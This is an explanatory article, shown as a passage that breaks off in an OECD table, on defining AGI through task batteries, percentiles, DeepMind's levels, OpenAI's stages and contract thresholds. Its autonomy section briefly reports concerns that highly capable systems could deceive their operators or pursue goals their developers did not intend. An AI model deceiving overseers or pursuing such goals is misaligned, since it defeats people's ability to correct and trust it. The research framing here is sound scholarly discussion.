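# Defining artificial general intelligence by performance on sets of tasks

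## What an operational definition of AGI has to settle

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system with roughly the breadth and level of ability of a human being. This definition doesn't specify how to check whether a particular system qualifies. Several groups of researchers have tried to specify this by choosing a set of tasks, a group of people to compare the system with, and the result it must achieve to qualify. They treat AGI as something to measure, much as psychologists measure memory or reading ability, and they borrow much of their vocabulary from psychology.

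The definition of AGI has practical consequences. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) point out in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* that AI companies write AGI into their mission statements, forecasters predict when it will arrive, and some researchers use it to mark the point where extreme risks begin. People who define the term differently can argue about these goals, predictions and risks for a long time without realizing that their definitions differ.

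### Where the term came from

Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland used the term in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), a paper about arms races that deals mostly with weapons built by molecular machines and has a short section on AI. He defined "advanced artificial general intelligence" as systems that are at least as complex and as fast as the human brain, can acquire general knowledge and reason from it, and can replace people in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations". His examples include organising a mine or a factory, piloting an airplane and planning a battle.

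Morris and colleagues read this as partly a definition by process, because it compares the machine's complexity with the brain's. But Gubrud then wrote that such systems need not copy the brain or be conscious, as long as they can replace human brains in those jobs. Later frameworks mostly keep this emphasis on what a system can do and drop the comparison with brains.

The researchers who popularized the term came up with it independently of Gubrud. Goertzel, in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, recalls that "in 2002 or so" he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on powerful AI and wanted a less provocative title than their working one, "Real AI". Shane Legg, who had worked for Goertzel and later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper that Legg co-wrote, dates the coinage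 to 2001 and adds that Legg did not know of Gubrud's article. The term "strong AI" already existed, but philosophers used it for a claim about whether computers have minds. Goertzel liked that the new term echoed the "g factor", the general intelligence that IQ tests are supposed to measure. He was less happy with the word "general", since no real system will be good at everything.

The book described AGI in terms of self-understanding, autonomous self-control, and the ability to solve varied problems and learn to solve new ones, without reference to human performance. Most later frameworks instead refine a definition that Morris and colleagues attribute to Legg and Goertzel, a machine able to do "the cognitive tasks that people can typically do". This definition measures machines against people and excludes physical work. Morris and colleagues note that it does not specify which tasks or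 which people.

According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*, Legg has since distinguished "minimal AGI", an agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most humans typically perform, from "full AGI", which covers the whole range of human cognition, including devising new scientific theories. The older wording does little to separate the two, though they are far apart.

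### The vocabulary of testing

Many American graduate schools have asked applicants to take the GRE, which includes a verbal section. An admissions committee uses the verbal score to judge how well an applicant reasons with words, which nobody can observe directly. The *Assessment Glossary* of the US National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME) defines a construct as the concept or characteristic that a test is meant to measure. In this case, the construct is verbal reasoning. Construct validity is the degree to which the score supports the committee's conclusions about the construct. A verbal section made up entirely of vocabulary questions would miss important parts of verbal reasoning, a validity problem that NCME calls construct underrepresentation.

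An operational definition states what to measure and what result counts. For example, "An applicant is ready for graduate study if she scores 600 or more on the verbal section." This settles every case but may still be a bad definition, because being easy to apply doesn't make it valid. A famous example in AI is Alan Turing's imitation game of 1950, in which a person tries to tell from written conversation whether the other party is a human or a machine. The procedure is clear, but Morris and colleagues object that in practice it often shows how easy the human judges are to fool.

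The GRE also has quantitative and writing sections. A set of tests given together so that their results can be interpreted jointly is called a battery, or a task battery when the items are tasks for an AI system.

A percentile is the percentage of people in a reference group who scored below a given score, so it depends on who is in the group. If 1,000 applicants take the verbal section and 850 of them score below 600, a score of 600 is at the 85th percentile. If the reference group were 1,000 professional editors instead, perhaps 400 would score below 600, and the same score would be at the 40th percentile.

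Testers can compare a score with a fixed standard, which is called criterion-referenced scoring, or with other people's scores, which is called norm-referenced scoring. A textbook chapter from Lumen Learning, a publisher of course materials, illustrates the difference with the GRE. In its example, 95% of graduate students who score 600 or above pass all their required courses. Under criterion-referenced scoring, the school should admit everyone who reaches 600, even if that is every applicant. But a department with too few places for them all may use norm-referenced scoring and admit only the top 10% of applicants, so some will be rejected however well they all score.

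AI frameworks that use percentiles fall somewhat awkwardly between norm-referenced and criterion-referenced tests. The researchers get the mark from a norm, the spread of human scores, but the AI systems are not members of the reference group, so any number of them can exceed its 90th percentile. Once the researchers have tested their human sample, the percentile corresponds to a definite score on those tasks and works as a pass mark, which testers call a cut score. A tester can also set several cut scores on one scale, as a glossary from the National Academies Press explains, to distinguish several levels instead of only pass and fail.

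### How psychologists sort abilities

A test battery for general ability needs a list of abilities to cover. Psychologists have derived such lists from test data for over a century.

Researchers first give many different tests to many people. For each pair of tests, they compute a correlation, which is near 1 if people who do well on one also do well on the other, and near 0 if the scores are unrelated. They then apply factor analysis, a family of statistical methods that accounts for the correlations with a smaller number of derived variables, called factors.

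Some invented figures show how this works. Take four tests: vocabulary, reading comprehension, number series and pattern puzzles. Vocabulary and reading correlate at 0.64. Number series and pattern puzzles also correlate at 0.64. Any verbal test paired with any puzzle test gives only 0.32. In the simplest model, a person's score on a test is her standing on a factor multiplied by a weight, the test's loading, plus something peculiar to that test. With standardised scores, two tests that share a single factor then correlate at the product of their loadings:

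$$r_{jk} = \lambda_j \lambda_k$$

A loading of 0.8 for every test reproduces the two correlations of 0.64. A single factor cannot also produce the correlations of 0.32, so the analyst needs two factors, one for each pair of tests. The correlation between the factors, written φ, must then satisfy 0.8 × 0.8 × φ = 0.32, so φ is 0.5.

This calculation produces a table of numbers in which the factors have no names. A researcher looks at which tests load on each factor and interprets each cluster of correlated scores as an ability, here perhaps "verbal knowledge" and "reasoning about new problems".

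Because the two factors correlate, the analyst can repeat the analysis on the factors and extract a general factor behind both. This step suits real data, because scores on different cognitive tests nearly always correlate positively. McGrew (2023), in *Carroll’s Three-Stratum (3S) Cognitive Ability Theory at 30 Years*, defines the resulting factor, psychometric *g*, as the one that accounts for the largest single source of shared variance in a collection of cognitive tests.

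The best-known taxonomy to come out of this work is Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, which has three levels, with *g* at the top, broad abilities in the middle and narrow abilities at the bottom. *Cognitive–Mathematics Relations*, a meta-analysis of standardised test batteries, defines the broad ability of comprehension-knowledge as the ability to understand and use culturally significant knowledge, including what a person has learned through education and experience. It defines fluid reasoning, another broad ability, as the ability to solve novel problems without relying on previously learned information or habits. Knowing what "lugubrious" means draws on comprehension-knowledge, while finding the rule behind an unfamiliar sequence of shapes draws on fluid reasoning. *Intelligence across humans and machines* places the narrow abilities of induction and quantitative reasoning under fluid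 reasoning, and those of word knowledge and listening ability under comprehension-knowledge, which it calls by an older name, crystallized intelligence.

The label "Cattell-Horn-Carroll" joins two separate theories, one by Raymond Cattell and John Horn and another that John Carroll published in 1993 after a very large programme of factor analysis. McGrew, who worked with both Horn and Carroll, reports that the test developer Richard Woodcock brokered the joint label in 1999 for practical reasons, while two test batteries were in preparation. Horn and Carroll both came to dislike the impression that they agreed, since they disagreed about whether *g* was anything more than a statistical product.

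The list of human abilities keeps changing. According to *Giftedness*, a review of theories of exceptional ability, Carroll's version had eight broad abilities and more than 70 specific ones. *Cognitive–Mathematics Relations* counts 17 broad abilities. *General Ability Level Moderates Cognitive–Achievement Relations for Mathematics* uses about eight, divided into more than 80 narrow ones. It notes that researchers split long-term retrieval into two abilities, learning efficiency and retrieval fluency, when evidence suggested that they were distinct. Anyone who defines AGI as covering the human abilities therefore has to say which version of the list they mean.

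CHC theory still appeals to AI researchers because the tests already exist. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, build their framework on the theory and point out that almost all the major individually administered intelligence tests came to follow it. But the theory relies on factor analysis of human scores, which groups tests by how people differ from each other, and researchers disagree about whether the same groups describe machines.

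### The choices

The phrase "the cognitive tasks that people can typically do" leaves at least six questions open, and anyone who turns it into a test answers all of them, whether deliberately or not.

Nobody can test a system on every task, so some tasks have to represent the rest. Morris and colleagues want tasks that resemble things people value in the real world. Burnell and colleagues want tasks that isolate a single ability, so that a failure points to a particular weakness. It is hard to find tasks that do both. Recalling word lists isolates memory fairly well, but few people have a practical use for it. Writing a legal brief is useful, but it draws on memory, reasoning and language together, and a system that is weak in one may make up for it with another.

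A definition also has to settle whether physical skills count. Morris and colleagues do not require them, because they think physical skills add to a system's generality but are not a prerequisite for AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues leave them out because they want to measure the mind rather than the quality of its sensors and motors. Under either definition, a system could qualify as AGI without being able to cook a meal in an unfamiliar kitchen, which is one of the tests the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has proposed for AGI.

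Frameworks that share the phrase "human level" compare systems with different groups of people. For levels above the lowest, Morris and colleagues compare a system with adults who have the skill in question, so only people fluent in English count for English writing. Hendrycks and colleagues use the well-educated adult as the standard. Burnell and colleagues propose a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. Whether a system has reached human level can therefore depend on the group chosen, since a system that writes better English than most adults may still write worse than most fluent writers.

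Frameworks set the pass mark in different ways. Some, such as Google DeepMind's levels, use percentiles, which require human test scores. Others measure coverage of a list of abilities, which requires a defensible list and a standard for each item. Hendrycks and colleagues take this approach, with a score on which 100% signifies AGI. Others, including OpenAI's, use stages that rank systems by the kind of work people can hand over to them. These stages require neither human test scores nor a list of abilities, but someone still has to judge when a system has reached each one.

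An aggregation rule turns many scores into a single pass or fail, and the choice of rule alone can determine the result. A system might score at the 90th percentile on seven of ten abilities and at the 10th on the other three. It passes if the rule requires at least the 50th percentile on most abilities. It also passes if the rule requires an average percentile of at least 50, since its average is 66. But it fails if the rule requires at least the 50th percentile on every ability. Researchers call such an uneven set of scores a jagged profile, and current AI systems tend to have one, so the choice of rule matters a lot in practice.

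Finally, an operational definition has to specify whether the test is of a model alone or of the model together with its harness, the software that supplies tools, memory and context management. Language models are usually used with a harness, and the same model can do much better with a good one than with none. Tests of humans normally restrict outside help, for example by banning calculators when testing mental arithmetic. Burnell and colleagues nevertheless prefer to test the whole system, including its built-in tools, because developers often do not disclose its inner workings and because people will not be using the bare model. They accept the awkward consequence that the intelligence they attribute to a model then depends partly on the software built around it.

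## Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI

Researchers at Google DeepMind classify AI systems by performance, which is how well a system does a task compared with people, and by generality, which is the range of tasks it does that well. They first published this scheme in 2023, presented a later version at the International Conference on Machine Learning (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2024, *Position*), and revised the text again in September 2025.

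### The six principles

The researchers reviewed nine definitions of AGI or similar concepts and drew from them six principles that they think any definition of AGI should follow.

The Google DeepMind researchers want a definition to concern what a system can do, not how it does it. There is no agreed method for checking whether a machine is conscious, so a definition that requires consciousness can't be applied. They also think the success of the transformer, the neural-network design behind current language models, shows that a machine can do well without learning the way people do. Most of the nine definitions already focus on capabilities, but this is weak support for their view because they chose the nine.

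The second principle is that a definition should require both generality and performance. In 2023 the AI researchers Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued that chatbots such as GPT-4 were already AGI, because they could discuss almost any topic and attempt a wide variety of tasks. Morris and colleagues reply that a model which can write code or do mathematics, but often makes mistakes, does not yet perform well enough to qualify as AGI.

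Under the third principle, cognitive tasks count, physical tasks are optional, and metacognitive abilities, such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask a person for help, are "key prerequisites". The argument is that developers can't prepare a system in advance for everything people will want from it, so a general system has to be able to learn.

Fourth, a system qualifies once it has shown that it can do the tasks, even if nobody deploys it. If the definition required a system to have replaced accountants, for example, a law against using it could keep it from qualifying even if it could do their job. Developers would also have to release a possibly dangerous system to find out whether it was AGI.

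The fifth principle, ecological validity, is that test tasks should resemble tasks people value in real life, including social and artistic ones. This may mean giving up some tests that are easy to score automatically. One of the nine definitions comes from Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, who proposed testing whether an AI could turn $100,000 into $1 million in several months. Morris and colleagues like that this is a long, complicated task with a result people care about. They object that it is narrow, and that a system aiming only at profit might make money in ways nobody intended.

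The last principle is to define a series of levels on the path to AGI instead of a single endpoint. People can then discuss the risks of each level as it approaches, and treat rival definitions as different points on one scale. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's definition corresponds to the lowest AGI level, and Legg's to the next. OpenAI's definition, which requires systems to outperform humans at most economically valuable work, corresponds to a level two steps above Legg's.

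### The matrix

The levels form a table with performance in the rows and generality in the columns. A narrow system does a clearly defined task or set of tasks, while a general system does a wide range of non-physical tasks, including metacognitive ones.

| Level | Performance required | Narrow examples | General examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software, compilers | Amazon Mechanical Turk |
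| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | SHRDLU, simple rule-based systems | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini (as of 2023) |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa, Watson, detectors of abusive comments | None at the time |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | DALL-E 2 | None at the time |
| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | A fully self-driving car (Level 4 or 5) | None at the time |
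| 5: Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold | None at the time |

Level 0 is for comparison. One example is Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace that can handle nearly any task without AI because it gives small jobs to human workers.

The Emerging level uses an unskilled person as the comparison and has no percentile. SHRDLU, a program from around 1970, followed typed English instructions to move blocks in a simulated world. It is classified as Emerging in the narrow column, and the chatbots of 2023 are classified as Emerging in the general column.

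A Competent system does at least as well as the median skilled adult, and higher levels are also measured against skilled adults. Morris and colleagues think that "Competent AGI" is closest to what most people have meant by AGI, and that reaching it may set off rapid social change.

"Levels of AGI" places DALL-E 2, OpenAI's image generator, at the Expert level because its pictures are better than most people can draw. The model falls short of the next level because it sometimes draws illegible text or hands with the wrong number of fingers. But the Expert level requires performance at the 90th percentile of skilled adults, which is a much higher bar, since a typical illustrator also draws better than most people.

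Level 4 was originally called "Virtuoso". Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, renamed it "Exceptional" because they thought the word described the level better, and Morris and colleagues adopted the change. They do not expect a self-driving car to be an AGI, since it would be a narrow system with very high performance at driving.

AlphaFold is Superhuman because it predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence better than the world's top scientists. A general system at this level would be an artificial superintelligence (ASI). It might also do things that no human can, such as communicating with animals by analysing their vocalisations and body language. A system that had any success at such a task would outperform all humans, so there are no human scores to base a threshold on.

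Morris and colleagues acknowledge that their placements of example systems are rough. For example, they list IBM's Watson as Competent, while Shah and colleagues cite its 2011 victory over two of the strongest players of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* as evidence of superhuman performance. Legg co-wrote both papers. Both ratings might be right, since IBM also used the name Watson for other products. But in that case the level belongs to a system doing a particular task, and the table names only the system.

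### How a system gets its rating

To rate a general system, a tester would choose a set of tasks. For each task, the tester would test a sample of skilled adults, find where the system's score falls among theirs, and assign the system a level. The system's overall level is the highest one it reaches on most of the tasks. A Competent AGI must reach the 50th percentile on most cognitive tasks, and it may be Expert or Superhuman at some of them.

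Morris and colleagues don't write this as a formula, but it's easy to do so. Let *T* be the set of tasks, *L(t)* the level that the system reaches on task *t*, and *p* the share of tasks it must pass. The overall rating is the highest level ℓ for which

$$\frac{\text{number of tasks in } T \text{ with } L(t) \ge \ell}{\text{number of tasks in } T} \ge p$$

The percentiles fix only *L(t)*. Morris and colleagues leave *T* and *p* open, so they offer a scheme for a benchmark to follow but no benchmark. They think choosing the tasks needs people from many organisations and disciplines.

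*Levels of AGI* says *T* should include language, mathematics, spatial reasoning, social intelligence, creativity and learning new skills, with some open-ended or interactive tasks that human judges might have to assess. Testers should keep adding new tasks, since nobody can list every task that a general intelligence could do. The paper leans towards including dangerous abilities such as deception and advanced biochemistry, tested in isolated environments, because most of these abilities also have good uses. But a public benchmark of these abilities could help malicious people train systems to be better at them.

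The word "most" leaves the value of *p* unclear. Morris and colleagues expect the required share to be "a very high percentage" but probably below 100%, since individual people are generally intelligent despite failing at many tasks. Elsewhere they write that a system that passes "the majority" of the benchmark can be assumed, for practical purposes, to have the corresponding generality. That is a looser requirement, since a majority could be only 51%.

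This vagueness also makes it harder to show that a system has *not* reached a level. Morris and colleagues say this simply requires finding tasks that people can typically do and the system can't. But if the system may fail some tasks, a critic who finds five such failures hasn't shown that it falls short of the level until someone specifies how many failures are allowed.

It is also unclear whether any tasks are compulsory. The table's general column includes metacognitive tasks, and they are prerequisites under the third principle. But when discussing testing, Morris and colleagues ask whether a system must always pass certain tasks, such as metacognitive ones. A chatbot that couldn't learn new skills could make up for this by passing enough other tasks, unless learning new skills were compulsory.

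Measured performance may also differ from what users get. Morris and colleagues estimate that DALL-E 2 is Expert in theory but perhaps only Competent in practice, because most people find it hard to write good prompts. They conclude that benchmarks should approximate performance in deployment. This conclusion is in tension with their fourth principle, under which a demonstration is enough. Testers could reconcile the two by having ordinary users operate the system during the test without releasing it to the public, but a tester who lets experts write the prompts could assign the same model a different level.

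### Ratings in 2023 and later

Morris and colleagues rated the leading language models of September 2023 as Emerging AGI. In their judgement, ChatGPT, Bard and Llama 2 were Competent at some tasks, such as short essays and simple programming, but only Emerging at most others, including mathematics and factual accuracy. They recommended that developers release each new model with its levels on different types of task. The rating was an estimate because no benchmark existed for it. Developers have since replaced the models it covered.

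The September 2025 revision repeats this rating but still dates the assessment to September 2023, and its table lists no chatbot released after that year. Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, cites the 2025 update as still saying that AI has reached Emerging but not Competent AGI. This is better read as the old rating reprinted than as an assessment of 2025 models.

Todd, who writes about AI, also assesses the models of early 2026 himself and agrees that they were not yet AGI. He judges them superhuman at reading and recalling information, and expert at programming tasks that take several hours. But he thinks they were worse than almost all humans at managing projects longer than a couple of days, learning from experience over long periods, and dealing with people who are trying to cheat them. This is one commentator's judgement, made without a common set of tests, and there are newer models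 now. But Todd uses the levels as Morris and colleagues intended, by considering where a system falls short as well as where it excels.

Later work from Google DeepMind has used the levels mainly for planning. Shah and colleagues built their safety research around Exceptional AGI, because a concrete level makes it easier to discuss which precautions would be needed. They found it plausible that developers would build such a system by 2030. They did not rate any existing general system on the scale, but they reported that OpenAI's o1 model reached the 89th percentile on a set of competitive programming questions. If the comparison group counts as skilled adults, this is just below Expert for that one task. They added that general systems were still mostly well below human experts on many tasks. In the same month, Dragan, Shah and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Taking a responsible path to AGI*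 that AGI "could be here within the coming years", which implies that it had not arrived.

In Google DeepMind's podcast episode *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (December 2025), Legg gave a 50% chance of minimal AGI by 2028 and expected full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI, The Decoder reports. He also proposed a test for minimal AGI. The system would have to pass a large set of typical human cognitive tasks, and then teams of people with full access would spend months looking for a weakness. It would qualify only if they found none. This is stricter than passing "most" tasks and avoids choosing a value for *p*, but the result would depend on how skilled and persistent the teams were.

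The tools for applying the levels were still missing in March 2026. When Burnell and colleagues announced their own framework that month, they pointed out that there were few empirical tests of general intelligence.

### Autonomy as a separate scale

Morris and colleagues use one scale for how much a system can do and a second for autonomy, or how much people let it do on its own. The autonomy scale describes how a person and an AI system divide up the work.

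| Autonomy level | Who does what | Example | Capability at which this becomes likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | The person does everything | Sketching with a pencil | None needed |
| 1: Tool | The person controls the task and automates minor parts | Using a grammar checker | Competent narrow AI |
| 2: Consultant | The AI does substantial work when the person asks | Summarising documents | Expert narrow AI or Emerging AGI |
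| 3: Collaborator | The person and the AI work as equals | Training with a chess program | Expert narrow AI or Competent AGI |
| 4: Expert | The AI leads and the person guides it or does subtasks | Using AI to advance scientific discovery | Expert AGI |
| 5: Agent | The AI works fully autonomously | A personal assistant that acts on its own | Exceptional AGI or ASI |

More capable systems make higher autonomy levels possible, but designers and users still choose which level to use. Morris and colleagues illustrate this with cars. Even if fully self-driving cars were everywhere, learners and people taking driving tests would need to drive manually, and some people would do so for pleasure. Manual driving might also be safer in extreme weather that disabled the car's sensors. A hospital could likewise use an Expert AGI only as a consultant and leave every decision to its doctors.

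A system's risks depend on both its performance and its autonomy. Using AI as a tool may make people lose skills, and using it as a consultant may lead them to trust it too much. Morris and colleagues associate full autonomy with misalignment, where a system pursues goals its developers did not intend, and with the concentration of power. They expect many of the most extreme risks to emerge at the Exceptional and Superhuman levels, where a system that outperforms its operators at most things might deceive them. An Exceptional AGI that only answers questions would be less dangerous than one that acts without supervision.

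The capability column contains predictions, and people may hand over work earlier than predicted. The 2023 table lists the personal assistant as still hypothetical and full autonomy as likely only with Exceptional AGI or ASI. According to Todd, by early 2026 models that had not reached Competent AGI could complete programming tasks lasting several hours. Morris and colleagues partly anticipated this, noting that a general system has uneven abilities, so people may give it more autonomy on the tasks it does best. In that case, its overall level is a poor guide to how people will use it.

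### The comparison with driving automation

Morris and colleagues hope their levels will help people discuss AGI, as standard levels of driving automation have helped people discuss self-driving cars. The driving standard, from the engineering association SAE International, also has six levels, from 0 (no driving automation) to 5 (full driving automation), but it sorts systems in a very different way.

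SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines the levels by the roles that the human user, the driving automation system and the rest of the vehicle are expected to play, not by their actual performance. For example, a person using adaptive cruise control at Level 1 is supposed to watch the road. If she looks at her phone instead, she still has the role of driver and the system is still at Level 1.

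SAE International's 2018 edition of the *Taxonomy and Definitions* goes further and says levels are "assigned, rather than measured". The manufacturer normally assigns the level based on what it designed the feature to do. The standard's committee thought no complete set of tests could conclusively establish a feature's level. A Level 5 feature doesn't automatically drop to Level 4 if it comes across a road it can't handle.

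The SAE numbers do not rank systems by quality either. Airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have operated at Level 4 for decades, and they are much easier to build than a Level 3 car for open roads in bad weather. The standard compares systems with human drivers only to set the range of Level 5, which requires a system to be able to operate anywhere a typically skilled driver reasonably could. The levels do not depend on whether a system drives better than 50% or 90% of human drivers.

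In Google DeepMind's matrix, by contrast, a higher level always means better measured performance. A car manufacturer can assign Level 4 to a feature because it designed the feature to pull over safely without human help, but an AI developer has to test a model to place it at the 90th percentile of skilled adults. The success of the SAE levels therefore suggests that a shared vocabulary is useful, but it is little evidence that percentile levels will work.

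The driving levels are much more like the separate autonomy scale, which also runs from a person doing everything to a machine doing everything. Morris and colleagues in effect distinguish driving levels from performance levels, since they would rate the performance of a car at SAE Level 5 as narrow AI at Level 4 or 5. Their 2024 abstract no longer mentions driving, though the comparison is still in the paper.

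SAE International also handles uneven systems differently, by giving each feature of a car its own level. One car may have cruise control at Level 1, a traffic-jam feature at Level 3 and automatic parking at Level 4, and the level at any moment depends on which feature is on. Morris and colleagues also want developers to publish the mixture of levels, but they give a general system one overall rating as well, so they still have to decide how many tasks count as "most".

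## Stages and economic thresholds used by OpenAI and the OECD

A tester who uses Google DeepMind's levels needs scores from skilled adults on every task. The 2018 charter of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, instead defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

"Most" in the charter's definition could refer to hours worked or to wages paid, and a system can meet one threshold without meeting the other. In an economy with 60 clerks who earn $20,000 each and 40 surgeons who earn $100,000 each, all working the same hours, a system that outperforms only the clerks can do 60% of the work by hours but only 23% by wages. The charter also doesn't say whether the system has to outperform a typical worker or the best one, or how much supervision a "highly autonomous" system may have.

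OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* describes AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". A system that answered every question better than people do, but couldn't carry out a job on its own, might meet this description but not the one in the company's charter.

In the charter, OpenAI promises that if a safety-conscious project comes close to building AGI first, it will stop competing with that project and start helping it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project succeeds within two years, so someone would have to estimate the odds of reaching AGI, which the charter defines only vaguely.

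### The five stages

In July 2024 Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had shown its employees a five-stage scale. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) gives the short descriptions from a document that Bloomberg reproduced, and the news site PYMNTS adds detail on the second and third stages. The descriptions include no tests, so the third column below gives the kind of evidence that each one suggests.

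| Stage | Reported description | Evidence that would fit | What the description leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: Chatbots | AI with conversational language | Conversations with users | How good the conversation must be |
| 2: Reasoners | Solves problems as well as a person with a doctorate | Scores beside those of people with doctorates | Which fields and which problems |
| 3: Agents | Acts for a user for several days | Records of jobs lasting several days | The success rate, and how much help people may give |
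| 4: Innovators | Aids in invention | Inventions to which the system contributed | How large the contribution must be |
| 5: Organizations | Does the work of an organisation | An organisation that the system runs | What kind of organisation, and how large |

OpenAI placed itself at the first stage and thought it was close to the second. According to Quartz, its leaders showed employees a research project with GPT-4 and said it showed human-like reasoning skills. Outsiders can't check a rating that depends on an internal demonstration.

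The order of the stages is also doubtful. AlphaFold, the protein-structure program, arguably aids in invention, which would put it at the fourth stage, yet it can't hold a conversation, as the first stage requires. The scale makes more sense as a forecast of the order in which chatbots would gain new uses.

Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress*, asked where AGI was on the scale, which the reported stages don't mark. The last stage seems to go well beyond human level, since no single person can do the work of a large organisation, so a system could meet the charter's definition before reaching that stage. OpenAI called the levels "a work in progress" in a post that Fanatical Futurist's *AI and intelligence* (2024) quotes, and Quartz reported that executives might change them after feedback from employees, investors and the board.

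### From AGI to an automated researcher

OpenAI has since put more weight on a different kind of milestone, a fully autonomous AI researcher. In March 2025 it wrote that it now saw the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless*. That August its chief executive, Sam Altman, called AGI "not a super useful term". He and the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, later set a goal of building such a researcher by March 2028. They said they would define what that means when the time came, and would not try to satisfy everyone with a definition of AGI.

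The company also set an earlier target, an "automated research intern" by September 2026. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announces that, by the company's own measurements, it has reached this target. It defines the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

OpenAI reports that by mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour workdays of agent time for every workday of human labour. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. The success rates are more relevant. OpenAI used an AI agent to classify whether coding agents had succeeded at tasks with a known outcome, and found that success generally rose between January and July. But a human intervened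 at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

Those interventions don't disprove the claim, because the definition allows human direction. But they show that the amount of direction allowed matters, and OpenAI specifies neither a limit on it nor a required success rate. The intervention figure is also for tasks shorter than the few days in the definition. An outside assessor would have to settle all of this before checking the result.

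The intern is still better defined than the five stages, since its definition includes a type of work and a rough length of task. *Research acceleration* doesn't place the intern on the old scale, where it wouldn't fit neatly. The third stage refers to how long the *system* acts, while the intern's few days refer to how long a *person* would need. A fast agent could do three days of human work in an hour.

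### AGI as a contract term

OpenAI was moving away from AGI as a single milestone, but for years its contract with Microsoft, one of its main investors, still provided that Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. In *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, the software developer Willison (2026) traces the idea to 2019, when OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies".

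Willison quotes a December 2024 report by The Information about an undisclosed 2023 agreement. Under that agreement, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum total profits to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion. This threshold isn't based on any theory of intelligence, but it makes some sense as a commercial term, since Microsoft would keep its rights until OpenAI could pay its early investors in full.

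In October 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced that an independent panel of experts would now have to verify any declaration of AGI by the company. Verification would end OpenAI's revenue sharing with Microsoft. It would also end Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which would otherwise last through 2030. Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products through 2032, including models developed after AGI. The Decoder objected that the companies had not published the panel's criteria or named its members.

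In February 2026, Microsoft and OpenAI said in a joint statement that the contractual definition of AGI and the process had not changed. Two months later they amended the agreement again. Microsoft (2026) says OpenAI's payments will continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", subject to a total cap. Microsoft's licence runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive. The announcement doesn't mention AGI, but Willison and The Decoder concluded that the clause was gone.

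A contract like this needs a definition that gives a yes or no answer and a date, because the two companies stop sharing revenue on the day of AGI. Researchers can leave a borderline system unclassified, or say that it is AGI in some respects. Under the October 2025 terms, OpenAI would have gained from an early verdict and Microsoft from a late one, which is a good reason to have an independent panel. But if the panel has no clear criteria, the companies will only argue over who sits on it instead.

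The public could also easily have misread the verdict. If OpenAI had built systems able to earn $100 billion, it could truthfully have said it had achieved AGI as the contract defined it, and most people would have taken this as a statement about what the systems could do.

### Economic value as a yardstick

There is a good case for defining AGI by economic value. Many people's hopes and fears about AGI concern jobs, wages and what an economy can produce. Customers also judge paid work independently of the developer, and can stop paying if it is bad. Much of this work is longer and messier than exam questions, which is why some researchers now build tests from it.

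But economic value depends on much more than ability. Suppose a system prepares tax returns as well as an accountant, and its developer sells 10 million returns a year at $200 each, for $2 billion. Then several rivals release equally good systems and the price falls to $5. The developer now earns $50 million from the same number of returns, though its system is as capable as before. Legal restrictions could also cut revenue. Conversely, a company might earn enormous profits from a narrow product that many people want.

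This objection is a strong one against a profit threshold. The reported clause refers to the *ability* to generate profits, so OpenAI might not have had to earn the money first. But anyone judging that ability would still have had to predict prices, competition and regulation.

The charter's definition is less exposed to this problem because it requires systems to outperform people, not to be hired. Assessors could test systems on samples of real jobs without deploying them, which would fit Google DeepMind's preference for potential over deployment. Demand still matters because it determines which work counts as valuable. If machines make translation nearly free, translation will make up a smaller share of the economy, and a system that excels at it will be further from meeting the definition. Assessors could avoid this by fixing a list of occupations and wages from a particular year, but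 the list would still leave out unpaid work, such as looking after one's own children.

### The OECD's nine scales

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, also wants to know how AI will affect work, but it rates AI's abilities before considering occupations. The OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities* gives two reasons. A modern economy has thousands of distinct work tasks, too many for a clear overview, and a single task usually requires several skills that AI may acquire at different times.

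The OECD released its AI Capability Indicators in June 2025 as a beta version. They consist of nine scales with five levels each. Level 1 covers problems that AI solved long ago, such as keyword search in the case of language, and Level 5 covers every aspect of the corresponding human ability. OECD's *Overview of current AI capabilities* gives these ratings for the best systems of November 2024:

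| Domain | Level | Systems behind the rating |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | Large language models such as GPT-4o |
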